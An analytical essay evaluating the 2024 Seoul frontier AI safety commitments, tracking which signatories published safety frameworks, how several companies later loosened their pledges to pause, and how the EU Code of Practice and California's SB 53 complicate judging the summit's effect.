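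## A worked evaluation: the Seoul safety commitments, 2024 to 2026

The promises companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are a good subject for a full evaluation because the text is public, it set a deadline, and several outside groups have checked what the companies did.

### What the companies promised

Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu (now known as Z.ai) from China. The UK and Republic of Korea governments published their promise as eight numbered paragraphs, which an evaluator can reduce to four questions:

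1. Did the company publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025?
2. Does the framework contain thresholds for intolerable risk, and a rule against developing or deploying a model that would exceed them?
3. Has the company followed the framework?
4. When the company changed its approach, did it publish the change and its reasons?

The rule in question 2 is strict. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep risks below its thresholds, so it would have to stop training the model as well as cancel its release. But each company sets its own thresholds. The text also allows companies' approaches to "evolve" as the science develops, which is why the evaluation needs question 4.

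The commitments cover only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. It is fair to ask question 1 of all sixteen signatories because each undertook to publish a framework, although a signatory that builds no frontier models could argue that it had nothing to report. It is fair to ask question 3 only of those that build frontier models.

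### The baseline: three existing frameworks

Three of the sixteen companies had a framework before the summit. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement in Seoul. Google may have timed its document for the summit, in which case the baseline already includes a little of the summit's effect.

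The British government acknowledged this head start in its statement. The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that the companies that had not already shared how they assess risks would now do so. The promise to publish therefore required almost nothing new of the three companies that already had frameworks, and could add frameworks from at most thirteen others.

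### Readings from 2024 to 2026

| Reading | Months after signing | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 0 | Three of 16 signatories have a framework | Baseline |
| February 2025 | 9 | Ten of the 16 have one, but only six have met every part of the promise | Mostly published, often incomplete |
| December 2025 | 19 | Twelve of what are now 20 signatories have one, the same number as in March | New publications have stopped |
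| July 2026 | 26 | Reviewers find that four leading companies have weakened or dropped pledges to pause | Fuller documents, weaker limits |
| November 2026 | 30 | Anthropic has revised its policy four more times since dropping its pledge in February | Still changing |

#### February 2025: a rush before the deadline

Naver, an internet company, published its framework in the summer of 2024. Most of the others published later. Meta published on 3 February 2025, Microsoft on 8 February, and Amazon and xAI on 10 February, the day the summit opened, though xAI's document was only a draft.

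Four more companies joined the commitments on 7 February. MLex names them as Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. By March, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve published frameworks, ten from original signatories and one each from Nvidia and Magic. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were harder to classify. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices.

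The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reached a less favourable verdict. It graded the original sixteen companies in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to fulfil every part of the promise. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−. The group also found every company's thresholds vague.

These results are compatible. If ten companies had published a framework and six had fulfilled the whole promise, four had published frameworks that fell short. An evaluator could therefore report 63% compliance by counting published frameworks, or 38% by counting companies that fulfilled the whole promise. The lower figure depends more on the judgement of the group that set the standard, because anyone can check whether a document exists, but people may disagree about whether its thresholds are clear enough.

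#### December 2025: what the frameworks contained

Nine months later, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) again counted twelve, and the same six signatories had published nothing. METR also recorded which frameworks contained each of nine elements, three of which correspond closely to the second question.

| Element | Of all 12 frameworks | From the 16 original signatories |
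|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 8 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 6 |
| All three | 6 | 6 |

The six companies with all three elements were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Three of them already had frameworks before Seoul. So by this measure, the summit led at most three of its sixteen original signatories to produce complete frameworks.

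The Midas Project also counted six fully compliant companies, but not the same six, since it counted Meta among the failures. METR recorded whether an element was present but did not grade how demanding it was. Two evaluators can agree on how many companies kept their promise and disagree about which ones did.

#### July 2026: weaker pledges to pause

The Future of Life Institute's expert panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework, more than two years after promising one.

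An evaluator relying on the panel's grades for safety frameworks would have missed much of this. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B− and Meta's from D+ to C−, while OpenAI's stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C. A company can earn a better grade by adding detail on threats and governance while removing the sentence that would oblige it to stop. To track the promise to stop, an evaluator has to compare that sentence across versions of the framework.

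Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members share the institute's concerns about catastrophic risks, which is a reason to check the finding against the companies' own documents. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the controls they need. This may be a fair objection to some grades, but it doesn't explain the missing framework. The Seoul text makes no exception for open models, and Meta, which had also released open models, published a framework.

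### Checking the companies' documents

#### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic made the clearest change. In earlier versions of its policy, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

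Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. In the first, the company has such a model or soon will, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which Anthropic described as likely enough to prepare for.

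Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could no longer show that a model was clearly safe or clearly dangerous, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had become more interested in competition than in safety. Some of the strongest safeguards also seemed impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the research organisation RAND says that the level of security needed to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The company also argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. An executive made the same point about competitors more bluntly in an interview quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

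The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund trace its escape clause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic widened the clause five months after signing in Seoul and four months before the Paris deadline. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, also stresses in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, though he accepts that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding.

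Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, let outside experts review it. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to a more positive view, because they thought it better to admit a constraint than to keep a pledge the company would not follow. They also point out that the old system gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force a costly pause.

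On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Crossing it would have required the company to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so the timing doesn't prove that it raised the threshold to avoid scrutiny. An evaluator would want to see dated drafts of version 3.0 before deciding whether it did.

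The policy has continued to change. An April entry in Anthropic's public log (2026) clarifies that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but does not restore the promise to do so. Later that month, Anthropic gave the trust that helps oversee the company the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. By November, METR listed version 3.4 of the policy.

#### OpenAI, Google and Meta

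Shortly before the Paris summit, OpenAI described its limits in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. It could deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or below, and continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or below. The company said it was working on a revision, which it published on 15 April 2025.

Under the new version, OpenAI still can't deploy a model with highly dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. But it may adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other developers' models if it says so publicly, overall risk does not increase and its own protection remains stronger than theirs. OpenAI also stopped listing persuasion among the main risks it tracks. These changes weaken the policy, though more narrowly than Anthropic's did. METR's December table could not show the new exception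 because it counts a halting rule with an exception as a halting rule.

Google's limits were conditional even at the Paris deadline. In its February 2025 framework, the company warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The July 2026 panel concluded that Google had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of the framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the April 2026 version still requires Google to judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model to the public.

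In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework with a longer document that covers loss of control as well as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. The panel credited the extra detail but concluded that Meta had weakened its commitment to pause development. It also criticised the company for not disclosing some of its thresholds.

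#### Whether the changes broke the Seoul promise

A strict reader would say Anthropic no longer meets the second part of the promise, because it may now continue when risks are above the level it recommends for the industry. A more lenient reader would point to the sentence that lets approaches evolve. Anthropic did what that sentence requires by publishing the new version, a list of changes and its reasons.

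Under the lenient reading, however, a company can set aside any paragraph by explaining why, so the promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model has no fixed content. It seems more reasonable to let companies change how they measure and reduce risk, but not to let them drop that promise. On that reading, Anthropic passed the fourth question and now fails part of the second. An evaluator should choose one reading before checking any company and apply it to all of them.

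### What companies did with their frameworks

Few facts about the companies' conduct are public. The institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. It based these ratings at least partly on the companies' own answers.

Anthropic has disclosed the most. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the deadline in its policy, and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it switched on stricter safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous requests about biological weapons, and it says its policy pushed it to develop these safeguards. These examples suggest that a framework can affect daily work. But Anthropic wrote its policy eight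 months before the Seoul summit, so they don't show that the summit affected its work.

Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model in April 2026 is also hard to attribute to the Seoul commitments. The company feared what hackers could do with the model, but version 3.0 of its policy had removed references to cyber operations two months earlier. A separate document that Anthropic wrote to comply with new laws does cover cyber-attacks. If either document influenced the decision, the one written to comply with the laws seems more likely to have done so.

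The evidence that the Seoul commitments changed behavior would be stronger if a company that wrote its first framework for the Paris deadline, such as Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, delayed or altered a model, and a record showed that staff cited the framework when they asked for the change.

### How much of the publishing Seoul caused

The publication dates are the best evidence that the commitments had an effect. Seven original signatories published their first framework between the summit and the deadline, at least four of them in the last eight days. If the dates had been random across those nearly nine months, the probability of such a cluster would be less than 1 in 30,000.

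The cluster shows that the deadline affected when companies published, but not always whether it made them publish earlier or later. A company that finished its framework in November may have held it back until the February summit, when it would attract more attention. Dated drafts could show such delays, though probably not all of the late publishers had a finished document waiting.

What happened after the deadline also supports an effect. Of the thirteen original signatories without a framework in May 2024, seven published one in the next nine months and six did not. If the eight signatories still without one in March 2025 had each had the same chance over the following nine months, the probability that none would publish is:

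(6 ÷ 13)⁸ ≈ 0.002

That is about 0.2%, which suggests that the pressure to publish fell after the summit. The calculation exaggerates the fall, because the remaining companies were probably the least willing to publish or had no frontier model to write about. Inflection AI and Samsung, for instance, had less reason than Meta to describe how they would handle the world's most capable systems.

Imitation is the main rival explanation. Anthropic claims that its 2023 policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and doesn't mention Seoul in that account. Magic published its framework in July 2024, seven months before it signed the commitments, so it didn't need to sign them in order to write one. But imitation alone would not explain why so many companies published in the same week. The most likely explanation is that other companies used the early frameworks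 as models and the summit gave them a date to publish by.

Comparing signatories with other companies adds little evidence about the commitments' effect. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign in Seoul and have no framework, but both signed the similar Chinese commitments and operate under Chinese rules. There are too few other frontier developers for a useful difference-in-differences estimate.

The summit also had the least effect on the companies where it would have mattered most. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which lead the panel's rankings, already had frameworks. The summit could only have affected what they kept in those frameworks, and all three later loosened their limits.

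### From company frameworks to law

By late 2025, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 covered much of what the Seoul commitments cover. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table compares both with the Seoul text, using the clauses that METR and the Future of Life Institute quote.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
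|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Levels of intolerable risk, with examples | Measurable tiers of risk, including at least one the model has not reached | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
| Unacceptable risk | Do not develop or deploy the model | Decide whether to proceed according to whether risks are acceptable | Review tests and safeguards when deciding to deploy |
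| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources | Define responsibilities at every level of the company | Follow the framework the company has published |

Both sets of rules clearly resemble the Seoul commitments, but the source of the resemblance is unclear. The quoted clauses contain no mention of Seoul. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for both sets of rules, and Anthropic says that voluntary standards, including its own, helped to inform them. Legislators could have learned about thresholds from the three frameworks that existed before the summit. If the drafters had relied on the Seoul text in particular, its most distinctive feature, the promise not to develop or deploy, would have been natural to copy. The EU Code has a similar provision, but the California clauses require a company to review its safeguards without specifying when it must stop development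 or deployment.

Seoul may have contributed indirectly. By February 2025, ten of the original signatories had a framework, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so legislators could present a legal requirement as something most large developers already did. That argument would have been harder to make if only three had one. Committee papers and early drafts would show whether anyone made it.

#### How the laws confuse later readings

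Once a law requires a company to publish a framework, publishing one is no longer evidence that a voluntary promise still works. The panel found that companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. An evaluator who compared February 2025 with July 2026 could easily credit the Seoul commitments with improvements that lawyers made to meet those deadlines.

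Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, but by June 2026 it had not published a safety framework. If it publishes one now, the Code would be a more plausible cause than the Seoul commitments.

A company may also address its voluntary commitments and its legal requirements in separate documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns extreme outcomes such as threats to human existence, while an incident is catastrophic under SB 53 if it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The company therefore handles the legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. An evaluator who scored the two documents together might conclude that Anthropic had made more voluntary promises, when some of the new text was required by law.

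California's law could even have encouraged companies to promise less. It requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so an ambitious commitment now carries a legal risk that it did not in 2024. Anthropic did not list this risk among its reasons for version 3.0, and OpenAI revised its framework before the law passed. It is still worth asking companies' lawyers whether they removed anything to reduce the risk.

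The best way to separate the effect of the Seoul commitments from that of the laws is to look at what only Seoul requires. Between 2025 and 2026, the frameworks generally became more detailed on thresholds and governance, which the laws also cover. But four leading companies loosened their promise to stop developing a model, a commitment that is absent from the quoted California clauses and weaker in the EU Code. This suggests that by 2026 the laws were shaping the frameworks more than the summit was, although competition could also explain the weaker pledges.

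### Four separate conclusions

A single grade for the Seoul commitments would combine a fairly clear success with effects that nobody has demonstrated. The percentages below are judgements based on the evidence above, and the claims are specific enough that later evidence could contradict them.

| Subject | Claim | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | At least three companies had a framework by February 2025 that they would not have had by then without the summit | 90% | Publication bunched before the deadline and then stopped |
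| Content | At least three frameworks contained a threshold or halting rule in December 2025 because of the summit | 60% | Five late publishers had thresholds, but could have copied them from earlier frameworks |
| Conduct | At least three companies have delayed, altered or withheld a model because of the summit | 10% | No public case, though companies may keep such decisions private |
| Law | The summit changed what the EU Code or SB 53 requires | 35% | The texts are similar, but earlier frameworks could explain this |

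The estimate for conduct is low partly because evidence is missing. It should rise considerably if Meta or Microsoft released an internal record showing that staff had delayed a model under a framework written for the Paris summit. The estimate for publication is much less likely to change, unless drafts show that most of the companies had planned to publish anyway.

### What a verdict in February 2025 would have missed

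Calling the commitments a success based on a count of documents on the last day of the Paris summit would have been reasonable, though too generous. The number of published frameworks had risen from three to ten, but no other signatory published one in the rest of 2025, and OpenAI loosened its limits within ten weeks. Anthropic's and Google's documents also already contained ways out of their promises to pause, which an evaluator might have assumed would last.

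Judging the commitments a failure from the Midas Project's grades would have been too harsh in some respects. Most signatories had missed part of the promise and none had earned better than a B−, but xAI replaced its draft with a finished framework in August 2025, Meta later wrote a more detailed one, and within the year both the EU and California had adopted rules built around such frameworks.

Meta's record would have contradicted both verdicts. Meta published a framework on time in February 2025, but the Midas Project counted the company among the failures. By July 2026 Meta's framework was more thorough, but its promise to stop was weaker.
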